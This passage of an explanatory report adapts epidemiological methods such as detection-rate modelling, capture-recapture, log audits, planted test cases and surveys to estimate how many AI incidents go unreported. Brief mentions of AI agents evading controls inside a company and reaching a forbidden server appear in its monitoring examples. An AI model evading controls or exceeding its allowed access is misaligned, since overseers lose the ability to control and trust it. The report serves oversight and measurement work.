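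Miami changed the most. Cases climbed rapidly in its second wave while deaths stayed fairly stable until mid-July. Cases began to fall only after deaths had started to rise, so the model attributes the whole response to deaths. Ward and colleagues suggest that people had come to see the virus as less deadly than they first thought. If the public came to treat AI incidents the same way, developers would face little pressure from a rising count until people died.

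The Miami result could have other explanations. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a slow response to cases can look like a response to deaths. Ward and colleagues think that averaging over 30 days reduces this problem but acknowledge that the two responses are hard to separate. The model also reproduced Miami's hospital admissions and deaths much better than its case numbers. If the assumed detection rates are right, 100 reported cases represented about 830 infections in the first wave but only about 290 in the second. Anyone who knew that testing had improved had good reason to worry less about a given number of cases.

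### Constant and drifting detection

R depends on how fast infections grow from one generation to the next, where a generation is the time it takes an infected person to infect others. A constant detection rate cancels out of this comparison, just as it does between two years' incident counts, but a changing one does not:

**apparent growth = true growth × (new detection rate ÷ old detection rate)**

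Suppose there are 1,000 infections in each of two generations, but detection rises from 10% to 15%. Reports rise from 100 to 150, so R appears to be 1.5 when it is really 1. Similarly, a rise in detection from 10% to 15.5% would be enough to produce the AI Incident Database's 55% increase between 2024 and 2025.

A single jump in the detection rate distorts only comparisons between counts from before and after it. If detection then stays at 15% and infections stay at 1,000, the third generation also produces 150 reports, and the apparent growth disappears. If detection keeps rising, reports will continue to overstate the growth in infections.

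White and Pagano (2010), in *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks*, proved that a constant reporting rate leaves a standard estimate of R unchanged, while a rising rate makes it too high and a falling rate makes it too low. They then examined a 2009 swine flu outbreak in La Gloria, Mexico, where a survey of 1,575 villagers had found 615 cases. Without correction, the first 16 days of data gave an R of 1.41. Adding missing cases at a constant rate raised this only to 1.42 or 1.43. When they instead assumed that reporting had improved from 40% to 90% during the outbreak, R fell to between 1.05 and 1.29, depending on how many villagers they assumed had caught the disease. At 1.05, the outbreak would have been barely growing. Because these reporting patterns were hypothetical, the results show how large the error could be but leave the true R uncertain.

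A constant detection rate still causes false precision. Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number*, tested this on 9,000 simulated outbreaks with reporting rates between 10% and 90%. One method divided reported cases by the reporting rate and treated the result as the exact number of infections. Its 95% intervals contained the true R only 75% of the time, compared with 94% for a method that allowed for chance in which cases were reported. The average error in R was almost the same, at 27% and 26%, so the simpler method's main fault was overconfidence. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* also warns of overconfidence in intervals that assume every infection is observed.

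Public health officials can sometimes spot gradual changes in the detection rate. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, a study of COVID-19 testing in the United States, suggests watching the percentage of tests that come back positive. A gradual change in that percentage can be a sign of such drift, although it can have other causes.

Drift in the detection rate affects people's behaviour as well as the case count. If there are 1,000 infections a day in the example city of a million people, raising detection from 10% to 15% raises the alarm from 0.18 to 0.26. People become more careful although the danger has not changed, and infections then start to fall.

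### An assumed detection rate

Ward and colleagues' model does not solve the problem of finding p. Their method is Bayesian: it starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it using the data. For a detection rate centred on 25%, their prior is a beta distribution with parameters 2,500 and 7,500. Its standard deviation is

**√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 10,001) ≈ 0.0043**

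or about 0.4 percentage points. Before the model sees any data, it is already 95% certain that p lies between about 24.2% and 25.8%. A researcher would be entitled to that much confidence after checking a random sample of 10,000 infections and finding that the authorities had detected 2,500 of them. In effect, Ward and colleagues assume p and do not learn it from the epidemic.

The model needs a strong prior on p, the share of infections that are reported, because the data cannot determine it. A hundred reported cases could be 10% of 1,000 infections or 50% of 200, and cases would grow at the same rate either way. Hospital data help only if the risk of hospitalisation is known, since thirty admissions could come from 1,000 infections with a 3% risk or 200 infections with a 15% risk. The model therefore also needs strong priors on how quickly infected people recover or go to hospital.

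The priors for the real cities are probably too narrow. Ward and colleagues took Miami's detection rates from estimates for all of Florida and Montréal's from estimates for all of Canada. Detection in one city could easily have differed from the wider average by more than a percentage point. They also assumed that p stayed constant within each wave, although other studies found that COVID-19 detection varied over time. Relaxing that assumption is difficult because changes in detection and changes in behaviour can produce similar case curves. Ward and colleagues suggest using independent evidence, such as virus levels in wastewater or surveys that test blood for antibodies.

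### Adding trust

People in Ward and colleagues' model take the reported count at face value. The following extension is original and untested. It multiplies the count by trust, *t*, a number from 0 to 1:

**a = 1 − (1 − t × C/N)^(1/k)**

If t is 1, people respond to the full reported count. If t is 0.5, they respond to 300 reported cases as they would to 150 if t were 1.

When reported cases are a small share of the population, the formula becomes simpler. For a small number x, (1 − x)^(1/k) is approximately exp(−x/k). Reported cases also average p times the true number of new infections per day, *J*. Substituting both gives

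**a ≈ 1 − exp(−(t × p ÷ k) × J/N)**

For a given number of true infections, the alarm therefore depends only on t × p ÷ k. Halving trust has the same effect on behaviour as halving detection or doubling k. A health authority that doubles its detection rate but loses half the public's trust will not change how people respond to the disease.

Reported cases and behaviour are not enough to tell these quantities apart. In the example city of a million people, the four situations below all produce 300 reported cases a day and an alarm of 0.45.

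| Trust (t) | Detection rate (p) | k | True infections per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.0005 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.00025 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.0005 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.0001 | 3,000 |

An observer who knows only the reports and the behaviour can estimate the ratio t ÷ k, but cannot tell whether people are trusting and calm or distrustful and easily frightened. The observer also cannot tell whether there are 600 or 3,000 infections a day. An independent estimate of p would show how many infections there are. Separating t from k would require direct evidence about trust, such as a survey.

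The multiplier assumes that people who ignore the count behave as if there were no danger. This is a strong assumption, since some people distrust official figures because they think the authorities are hiding something. A fuller version would set perceived cases at t × C + (1 − t) × B, where *B* is the number of cases people would assume without the count. If the authorities report 300 cases and people would otherwise assume 1,000, a t of 0.5 gives 650 perceived cases and an alarm of 0.73, compared with 0.45 under full trust. In this example, lower trust makes people more cautious. The same could happen with AI incidents if the public suspects developers of covering them up.

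*Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (2026) proposes a policy for handling people's reports of whether they got vaccinated, wore masks or kept their distance. Because people may misreport these things, the policy weights their reports by how credible they seem. This weight is similar to t, but it reflects how much the authorities trust the public, whereas t measures how much the public trusts the authorities' count.

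### Did trust affect behaviour during COVID-19?

Studies of the pandemic disagree about how much trust mattered. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2024), in *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling*, found that it explained little. They used a large survey of Facebook users in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom between May 2021 and June 2022. Over time, the share of people who wore masks in public had a correlation of 0.88 with the average share who received news from seven kinds of source, including scientists, journalists and politicians. Weighting each source by the share of people who trusted it hardly changed the correlation.

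But that test could not have detected a general loss of trust, because the researchers divided the weighted total by the sum of the weights. If trust in every source had fallen by half, the result would have been the same. They found that it made little difference which sources people trusted more than others. We can learn almost nothing from this about t, people's overall trust in the count.

In a later paper, *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025) found that mask wearing in Italian regions correlated only weakly with exposure to news, with correlations ranging from about 0 to 0.6 across regions and sources. They left trust out of the analysis, partly because the data were too sparse. The abstract nonetheless lists trust, along with awareness and beliefs, among the factors that explained behaviour poorly, which makes the paper appear to support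 the first.

Studies that compared individuals found a larger role for trust. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* analysed survey responses from 23,733 people in 23 countries. People who trusted their government more on COVID-19 were more likely to report washing their hands, avoiding crowds and quarantining themselves. The effect was modest, as people whose trust was one standard deviation higher typically scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher on these behaviours. *Trust predicts COVID-19 prescribed and discretionary behavioral intentions in 23 countries* considered trust alongside the officially announced number of victims, and found that trust predicted people's willingness to take precautions.

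Whom people trust also seems to matter. In *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, people with more trust in national and local institutions were more likely to wear masks and keep their distance, while trust in national political leaders predicted neither. *Trust in the scientific research community predicts intent to comply* (Han, 2022) compared several kinds of trust in an international survey and found that trust in scientists best predicted whether people intended to follow preventive measures. For AI incidents, these results suggest measuring trust in the body that publishes the count separately from trust in the companies that supply the reports.

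Other influences may be stronger than trust. Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues (2021), in *In science we (should) trust*, asked people in nine countries how likely a fictional person was to stay at home and keep their distance. Respondents' expectations about what other people did and approved of influenced their answers more than any other characteristic the researchers measured. Proverbio and colleagues (2024) suspect that people wore masks mainly because of government rules, especially early in the pandemic. If so, an alarm function records some compliance with the law as public concern.

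Most of this evidence is self-reported behaviour or intentions, and people who trust the government may be more inclined to say they follow its advice. The correlations also do not show that trust caused the behaviour. The surveys measured trust in governments, scientists and news sources, whereas t is trust in a published number. Someone can trust the health ministry and still doubt that it knows how many people are infected.

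### When public response changes the detection rate

In Ward and colleagues' model, alarmed people avoid infection but are no more likely to get tested. In *A Behaviour and Disease Model of Testing and Isolation* (Ryan, Hickson and colleagues, 2025), the public's response changes the detection rate. Some people in this model would seek a test if they had symptoms, and others would not. Those who test positive isolate, which makes them 75% less infectious. People willing to test are also more cautious in general, and half as likely to catch the disease.

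In one epidemic model, people become willing to test because others around them are willing, because reported cases are high, or on their own. They can also lose interest. The researchers assume that 18% of infections cause no symptoms and that 90% of willing people with symptoms test positive, so only about 74% of infections would be detected even if everyone were willing.

When Ryan and colleagues modeled a stronger public response to reported cases, reported cases rose and true infections fell. A rise in reports led more people to get tested, which produced more reports and put more infectious people into isolation. The researchers call this a "reporting epidemic". Anyone who judged the response by reported cases would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

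This feedback needs some reported cases to get started. When the researchers removed nearly all independent decisions to test, the disease spread widely but few cases were reported. A response to reported cases also could not prevent an outbreak, since it began only after people had tested positive. But if more than 60% of people were willing to test from the start, the simulated outbreak died out, even for a disease whose R would be as high as 2.1 without precautions.

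Ryan and colleagues also studied a disease that never disappears because immunity wears off. When people had little influence on one another's willingness to test, reported cases were close to zero while true infections were at their highest, so the disease appeared to have been eliminated. As social influence grew, reported cases first rose because more people got tested, then fell because there were fewer infections to find. The following invented figures show the pattern.

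| Detection rate | True infections | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,000 | 70 |
| 30% | 700 | 210 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 |

The first and last rows have the same number of reported cases, but the first has ten times as many infections. From the first row to the third, reported cases more than triple while infections fall by 60%.

These results come from simulations. Ryan and colleagues chose the behavioural settings to produce waves of testing like those in real survey data, and assumed that everyone who wanted a test could easily get one. The model shows how reported cases and true infections can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. The researchers advise looking at testing rates alongside case numbers. Low case numbers are reassuring if most people with symptoms get tested, but if hardly anyone does, the disease could be widespread. A regulator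 with 70 AI incident reports would similarly need to know how thoroughly developers, users and journalists had been looking for incidents.

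## How can a regulator estimate the detection rate?

A regulator cannot work out the detection rate from the reported count alone, no matter how many years of reports there are. Suppose incidents happen independently of one another, at an average of *m* a year. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If each incident has the same probability *p* of entering the record, the number of recorded incidents also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of

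**m × p**

As with infections, a yearly count that varies around 100 could reflect 1,000 incidents with 10% recorded or 200 with half recorded. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the product of *m* and *p* but no information about how to split it. Statisticians say that *m* and *p* are not identifiable, because no amount of data of this kind could determine their separate values. As *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out, the record is always consistent with complete reporting.

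A regulator also cannot estimate the detection rate just by knowing which factors accompany high counts. If countries with more technology journalists have higher counts, the journalists may be finding a larger share of incidents, or those countries may use more AI. The statistical model in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) can separate effects on reporting from effects on the true count only with some data known to be complete or outside knowledge of the rates involved. For AI incidents, this extra information could come from a second list, a sample of logs, deliberate tests or people's own accounts of harm.

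### Comparing two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If 30% of the next catch carry a mark, the biologists probably marked about 30% of the fish in the lake. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to lists of incidents.

Suppose companies have reported 120 incidents to a regulator and hospitals have recorded 80, of which 24 are also among the companies' reports. The companies therefore reported 30% of the incidents the hospitals knew about. If they reported 30% of all incidents, there were 400:

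**total = list A × list B ÷ incidents on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400**

The lists contain 176 different incidents between them, so their estimated combined detection rate is 44%. This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small. Chapman's version reduces the error by adding 1 to each number and subtracting 1 at the end, which gives 121 × 81 ÷ 25 − 1, or 391. The standard error is about 57, so the 95% range is roughly 280 to 500.

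Both formulas assume that the lists cover the same kinds of incident over the same period, contain no false entries and have been matched accurately. If a clerk misses eight of the 24 matches because the company and the hospital described the incidents differently, the counted overlap falls to 16 and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate rises to 600.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails because severe incidents tend to appear on both. Suppose each list contains 90% of 100 severe incidents and 10% of 1,000 minor ones. Each list then has 190 entries, 91 of them shared, so the formula gives 397 incidents when there were 1,100. A regulator can fix this by estimating severe and minor incidents separately, which gives the correct totals of 100 and 1,000.

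That remedy does not work when both lists draw on the same source. Suppose newspapers cover 200 of 1,000 incidents, and two databases each include 120 of those 200, with 72 in both. The formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 72 = 200, the number of incidents the newspapers covered. It leaves out the other 800 because they could not appear in either database.

AI incident databases have this problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. AIAAIC was one of the AIID's seven most frequent submitters, and four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents. The AIID's most common sources were large American and British news outlets, led by the *Guardian*. An incident that the *Guardian* covers could easily reach both databases, and one that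 no journalist hears about will probably reach neither.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), an aviation-safety database that combines accident records from 128 sources, shows an extreme version of the same difficulty. The team planned to compare it with two worldwide compilations and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But they had already copied both compilations into the database, and they dropped the estimate because no statistical adjustment can make a list independent of a database that contains it.

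A regulator who suspects that two lists are dependent can at least find out how much it matters. In the example of companies and hospitals, 96 incidents are only on the companies' list, 56 are only on the hospitals' list and 24 are on both. The number on neither list is

**odds ratio × (A only × B only ÷ both) = odds ratio × 224**

The odds ratio measures how much being on one list raises the odds of being on the other. It is 1 if the lists are independent.

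| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 288 |
| 1 | 224 | 400 |
| 3 | 672 | 848 |
| 10 | 2,240 | 2,416 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell from the lists which row is right. A third list, from police, helps only partly. The analyst can see how strongly the companies' and hospitals' lists overlap among incidents the police recorded, but has to assume that the overlap is just as strong among incidents the police missed.

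Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every capture-recapture estimate rests on an untestable assumption about the incidents missing from every list, and that models that fit the lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise analysts who cannot justify any such assumption not to publish an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues follow a similar rule for AI incidents and give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

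### Counting repeated reports

Chao's lower bound asks for less than a full estimate does. It uses the number of incidents with exactly one report, f₁, and the number with exactly two, f₂:

**incidents with no reports ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

Suppose a regulator knows of 180 incidents, of which 100 have one report, 40 have two and 40 have three or more. The formula gives at least 100² ÷ 80, or 125, unreported incidents, for a total of at least 305. The 125 would be the best estimate rather than a minimum if every incident were equally visible, but then only about 13 incidents would have three or more reports. The actual figure of 40 suggests that some incidents are much easier to see than others, and the hardest to see are the most likely to have no reports.

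Newspapers that copy one another's stories usually lower the bound, because they turn incidents with one report into incidents with two. The bound is then less informative but still safe to use as a minimum. Poor matching is more dangerous because it raises the bound. If an editor fails to notice that two reports describe the same incident, one incident with two reports is counted as two incidents with one each.

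Epidemiologists have applied similar reasoning to contact tracing. *Sensitivity of contact-tracing for COVID-19 in Thailand* uses the number of patients with one traced contact, two traced contacts and so on to estimate how many patients had contacts but the tracers found none of them.

The method requires repeated sightings of the same incident or person. During the pandemic, several researchers applied it to daily case counts instead, treating one day's new cases as f₁ and the previous day's as f₂. Li, Dushoff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics*, call this fundamentally flawed. With a steady 100 reported cases a day, this version of the formula gives 98 hidden cases a day, whether the real number is 50 or 5,000.

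Duplicate reports can also show how readily people report a lasting problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report of an incident to establish that it exists, and any later reports to estimate the reporting rate. Suppose a chatbot fault, once reported, attracts one further complaint every 20 days on average. If complaints arrive at a steady rate, a fault that lasts 30 days has a 78% chance of being reported at least once. The estimate will be too high if news coverage of the first complaint prompts the others.

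### Auditing a random sample of logs

A developer's logs contain incidents that nobody reported, so a regulator could have reviewers read a random sample. If they find six incidents in 10,000 sessions, and the developer handled 50 million sessions that year, the estimated total is

**all sessions × incidents found ÷ sessions sampled = 50,000,000 × 6 ÷ 10,000 = 30,000**

Because the reviewers found only six incidents, the 95% range for the total is wide, from about 11,000 to 65,000. If the public record contained 900 incidents from those 50 million sessions, the detection rate would be 3%, with a range of about 1.4% to 8%. Reading ten times as many sessions and finding 60 incidents would narrow the range for the total to between 23,000 and 39,000. If the reviewers found no incidents in 10,000 sessions, the total could still be as high as 15,000.

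For rare incidents, reviewers' mistakes can matter more than chance. The standard correction is

**true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

The catch rate is the share of real incidents that the reviewers recognise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that they wrongly flag. Suppose they flag six sessions in 10,000 and recognise 80% of real incidents. The corrected total is about 31,000 incidents if they wrongly flag one harmless session in 10,000, but about 6,300 if they wrongly flag five. A regulator using an AI model as the reviewer would therefore have to measure its false-alarm rate very precisely. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) makes a similar correction with error rates supplied by the makers of medical tests. Nobody supplies such rates for reviews of AI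 logs, so the regulator would need a second team to recheck both flagged and unflagged sessions.

A random audit also solves the main problem with capture-recapture, because a random sample is independent of any list. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combined an audit with existing reports to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Hospitals had already reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had reported.

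The researchers kept the 64 known recurrences and used the audit only to estimate the rest. Of the 200 patients in the audit, 188 were not among the reported cases, and 19 of those 188 had a recurrence. Applying the same share to all 965 patients without a reported recurrence gives

**64 + 965 × 19 ÷ 188 ≈ 161.5**

The hospitals had therefore reported about 40% of recurrences. The 95% range for the total was 130 to 204, compared with 120 to 263 for Chapman's formula on the same data. Trained reviewers can also disagree. Reviewers in the audit classed three patients as free of recurrence, although an earlier check under the same protocol had confirmed that their cancer had returned.

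*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for such an audit. The organisers should tell people that they are in the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that being chosen cannot affect who comes forward. They also have to link each result to any earlier report and keep refusals very low. A regulator auditing an AI developer should therefore choose the sessions after the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer that knew the sample in advance could report every incident in it and no others. Deleted logs are equivalent to refusals, and could bias the result badly if users tend to delete their most distressing conversations.

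Logs also show only what happened in the session. A reviewer can see that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but usually cannot tell whether the user took it. A log audit therefore counts dangerous answers, but the regulator would need other data to count injuries.

### Sending in test cases

A regulator can also test a reporting process by submitting incidents it already knows about. If the regulator sends 50 realistic test complaints to a company's complaints channel and 15 become incident reports, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a 95% range of about 19% to 44%. If the same channel produced 120 genuine reports, about 400 genuine complaints should have become reports, with a range of roughly 270 to 630.

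Test cases measure only the stages after they enter the reporting process. If people notice half of all incidents, attribute 60% of those to AI, and complain about every incident they attribute to AI, a channel that passes on 30% of complaints has an overall detection rate of only 9%. To test the earlier stages, a developer could plant incidents in its own systems and see whether its monitoring staff notice. For example, it could have an agent try to reach a forbidden server in a sealed copy of the network.

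The result is also misleading if the test cases are easier or harder to spot than real ones, or if staff recognise them and take extra care. Invented complaints take up investigators' time, and someone has to keep a list of them and remove them before anyone publishes a count. A regulator might instead check how many incidents from court judgments appear in a public database. However, lawsuits attract journalists, so the database probably contains a larger share of these incidents than of incidents in general.

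### Scaling up from severe incidents

If severe incidents are much easier to detect than minor ones, a regulator could count those and infer the rest:

**total = severe incidents recorded ÷ (detection rate for severe incidents × severe share of all incidents)**

If 12 severe incidents are on record, 90% of severe incidents are detected, and 2% of all incidents are severe, the estimated total is 12 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02), or about 670 incidents. Chance variation in the count of 12 alone gives a range of roughly 340 to 1,160. If only 1% of incidents were severe, the estimate would be about 1,330.

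During the pandemic, researchers often estimated infections from deaths in this way. Byambasuren, Dobler and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, checked the method against 17 surveys that tested a random sample or all of a local population for antibodies. They assumed that 1% of infected people died. In the 15 places with enough data, the surveys typically found 1.8 times as many infections as the deaths implied. The two estimates were within a factor of four of each other in 11 of those places. Reported cases were much less accurate, and eight of the 17 surveys found more than ten times as many infections as had been reported.

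The method did worst where its assumptions were least reliable. In the German village of Neustadt-am-Rennsteig, which had 883 residents, the method estimated from deaths that 34% had caught the virus, while the survey found 8%. The higher figure corresponds to only three deaths. In Guilan, Iran, and in Los Angeles County, the surveys found nearly 13 times as many infections as the method estimated. Possible reasons include unrecorded deaths, a fatality rate below 1% and errors in the surveys.

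It is also risky to assume that people report almost all severe harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. If the detection rate for the 12 severe AI incidents above were 4% instead of 90%, the estimated total would be 15,000 instead of 670.

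For AI, the severe share may be the less stable of the two assumptions. If a developer halved the number of severe incidents and left minor ones unchanged, a regulator who still assumed a 2% severe share would wrongly conclude that total incidents had halved. Scaling up from severe incidents is therefore a poor way to judge safety measures that target the worst harms.

### Asking people whether they have been harmed

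Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone. Suppose a country has 40 million chatbot users, and ten of 5,000 randomly chosen users say that a chatbot's advice led to a particular injury in the past year. The estimated total is 40 million × 10 ÷ 5,000, or 80,000, with a 95% range of about 38,000 to 147,000. Dividing the reported count by that total gives the detection rate.

But if one in 500 uninjured respondents misreads the question or remembers an injury from an earlier year, those mistakes will produce ten false reports. Antibody surveys face the same problem. If 1% of people have had an infection and a test wrongly gives 2% of the rest a positive result, about two-thirds of the positives will be false. Byambasuren and colleagues note that most COVID-19 antibody tests had false-positive rates below 2%, which could still cause many errors where infections were rare. In the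 Faroe Islands and the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, the surveys implied fewer infections than the authorities had recorded, although the numbers in both places were small.

Rare harms are hard to measure even with very large surveys. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) gives estimates from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks Americans about both reported and unreported crimes. For people aged 18 to 20, the estimated rate of sexual assault was 1.2 per 1,000 in 2014 and 10.1 per 1,000 in 2018. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics warns that the 2014 figure is based on ten or fewer cases or has a very large margin of error.

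Surveys can also show the stages at which incidents drop out of the count. In most of the antibody studies that asked, the majority of people with antibodies remembered having had symptoms. Byambasuren and colleagues concluded that many sick people had not been able to get tested or had not sought a test. An AI survey could ask whether people realised that AI was involved, whether they complained and to whom. A regulator could use the answers to estimate separately how many incidents are lost at several of these stages. But no survey can count harm that people do not know about, such as a discriminatory rejection by a hiring program.

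### Starting with a prior

A regulator with only rough outside knowledge of the detection rate can use Bayesian methods, expressing that knowledge as a prior for *p* and combining it with the count. Because the count cannot separate *m* from *p*, the prior largely determines the answer. The following results assume 100 recorded incidents and no outside knowledge of *m*, and they ignore chance variation in the count.

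| Prior for p | 95% of the prior lies between | Middle estimate of total | 95% range of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred near 20%, fairly confident | 13% and 28% | 500 | 350 to 780 |
| Centred near 20%, vague | 3% and 48% | 560 | 210 to 3,600 |
| Centred near 5% | 2% and 10% | 2,100 | 1,000 to 6,100 |

Ten more years of reports at 100 a year will not change these ranges. With the usual neutral prior for *m*, the count does not change the regulator's distribution for *p*.

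A regulator who tries to avoid the problem by treating every detection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely makes it worse. Bradshaw and Blei cite a proof that this assumption can make the expected number of incidents infinite. Detection rates close to zero imply enormous totals, and the assumption gives those rates enough weight to dominate the average.

Informative priors can still be useful when they come from good data. Bradshaw and Blei studied 1,973 American colleges, where reported sexual assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018 while the number of students hardly changed. They used the national crime survey to set priors for both the assault rate and the reporting rate. Their prior for a typical college was that about 22% of assaults are reported. Their results suggest that reporting rates rose over the period and varied widely between colleges, so a college with a high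 count may have students who are more willing to report. They also checked that their model could predict reports that weren't used to fit it. This tests only the product of *m* and *p*, because a model with half as many assaults and twice the reporting rate could predict the same reports.

Ward and colleagues also could not estimate *p* from case counts in their epidemic model, so they too took it from outside studies. For AI incidents, the most defensible prior would come from an audit or a set of test cases. A regulator who relies on experts' guesses should publish results for several priors, so readers can see how much the total depends on the choice of prior.

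### Allowing for late reports

Recent counts are usually too low because some reports have not arrived yet. If a regulator has 40 incidents for the last quarter, and half of a quarter's reports have normally arrived by this point, the expected final count is

**reports so far ÷ share that normally arrives by now = 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80**

Even if the 50% figure is exactly right, random variation gives a 95% range of roughly 60 to 100. The regulator can estimate the share from earlier quarters if the database records both when each incident happened and when its report arrived.

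The correction goes wrong if reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose a new law sets a 72-hour deadline, so that 80% of reports have arrived instead of 50%. The 40 incidents then imply a final count of 50, but a regulator who still assumed 50% would announce 80 and cause unnecessary alarm. News-based databases are also difficult to correct because editors may add incidents years later, as when the AIID added a 2021 arrest in 2026. A regulator could deal with this by comparing each year's count as it stood after a fixed period, such as 12 months.

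If 10% of incidents are ever reported, an estimate of 80 expected reports corresponds to about 800 incidents. Estimates of *p* also have to use counts of the same age. If reports of last month's incidents are still arriving, comparing them with an audit of last month's logs would make the detection rate look too low.

### How much detection rates vary

Results from decades of voluntary reporting in medicine suggest that a detection rate borrowed from another country, product or year can be badly wrong, though borrowing a rate would be much cheaper than measuring one.

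*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared voluntary reports of side effects with the results of intensive monitoring. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. A regulator with 100 reports would estimate about 1,700 reactions using the median, but 560 or 5,000 using the ends of that range. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median across 19 studies was 85%.

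Detection can vary just as much within a single reporting system. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) compared voluntary reports to the American government with rates from studies that monitored vaccinated patients. The system received reports of 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the seasonal flu vaccine, but 76% after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Doctors may have been watching the new vaccine more closely. If so, heavily publicised AI products could have much higher detection rates than familiar ones, and comparing raw counts would overstate their relative danger.

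During COVID-19, detection rates differed widely between countries and changed within months. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies* found a median of 18.1 infections per confirmed case in 49 national studies, with the middle half ranging from 5.9 to 38.7. *Seroprevalence trends of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in the adult population* found that the ratio in São Paulo fell from at least 8.9 in June 2020 to 4.3 in January 2021. A regulator still using the June ratio in January would have overestimated infections by a factor of about two. AI products and the press coverage of them also change quickly, so a regulator would probably have to repeat an audit at least once a year and after any major change in reporting rules.

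### Choosing a method for AI incidents

The best method depends largely on who can see the incident and who holds the records.

| Kind of incident | Most suitable method | Who would have to supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Capture-recapture, with severe and minor crashes separate | Operators, police, hospitals and insurers |
| Dangerous chatbot answers | Random log audit combined with existing reports | Developers |
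| Agents evading controls inside a company | Log audit and planted test incidents | Developers |
| Discrimination by hiring software | Audit of a random sample of hiring decisions | Employers and software vendors |
| Deepfake scams | Survey of victims | A national statistics office |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Survey of victims, or Chao's lower bound from repeated reports | Victims and security firms |

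Robotaxi crashes suit capture-recapture because several organisations may record the same crash for different reasons. A hospital, for example, treats an injured cyclist whether or not the operator files a report. The lists are unlikely to be fully independent, since police who attend a crash may prompt the operator to report it. Epidemiologists also use lists that are not fully independent. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* matched laboratory results with official notifications, although a positive result could easily lead a doctor to notify the authorities. When one record makes another more likely in this way, a regulator could treat the estimated total number of crashes as a probable minimum.

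Reviewers could judge cases in chatbot logs one at a time, but to audit hiring software they would need to compare many similar applicants or rerun the software with details such as sex or age changed. They would also need employers to keep rejected applications and the version of the software that assessed them.

Deepfake scams are better suited to surveys because most victims eventually discover that they have lost money. But victims may not know whether a voice on the phone was synthetic, so a survey would count scams more reliably than AI scams. Banks could help by preserving recordings and payment details for a sample of cases.

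A regulator can commission surveys, send test complaints and compare police and hospital records without help from AI companies. To audit logs, it needs the companies to have kept them, and it needs either the companies' cooperation or a legal power to inspect them. It also needs privacy safeguards for the users whose conversations the reviewers would read. Without logs, a regulator has almost no way to estimate how many incidents happen entirely inside a developer's network, where there are no victims to survey and no outside records to compare.

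## What have attempts to correct AI incident counts found?

In three studies from 2026, researchers tried to determine whether AI incidents are becoming more or less common relative to use. They corrected counts for some combination of exposure, late reports and media attention, but did not measure the detection rate. Sean McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) in a 2021 paper, co-authored all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

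### News reports and mandatory crash reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and to report the cars' mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the AIID. If the press covered a steady share of crashes, self-driving incidents in the AIID should rise and fall with the collisions that companies reported.

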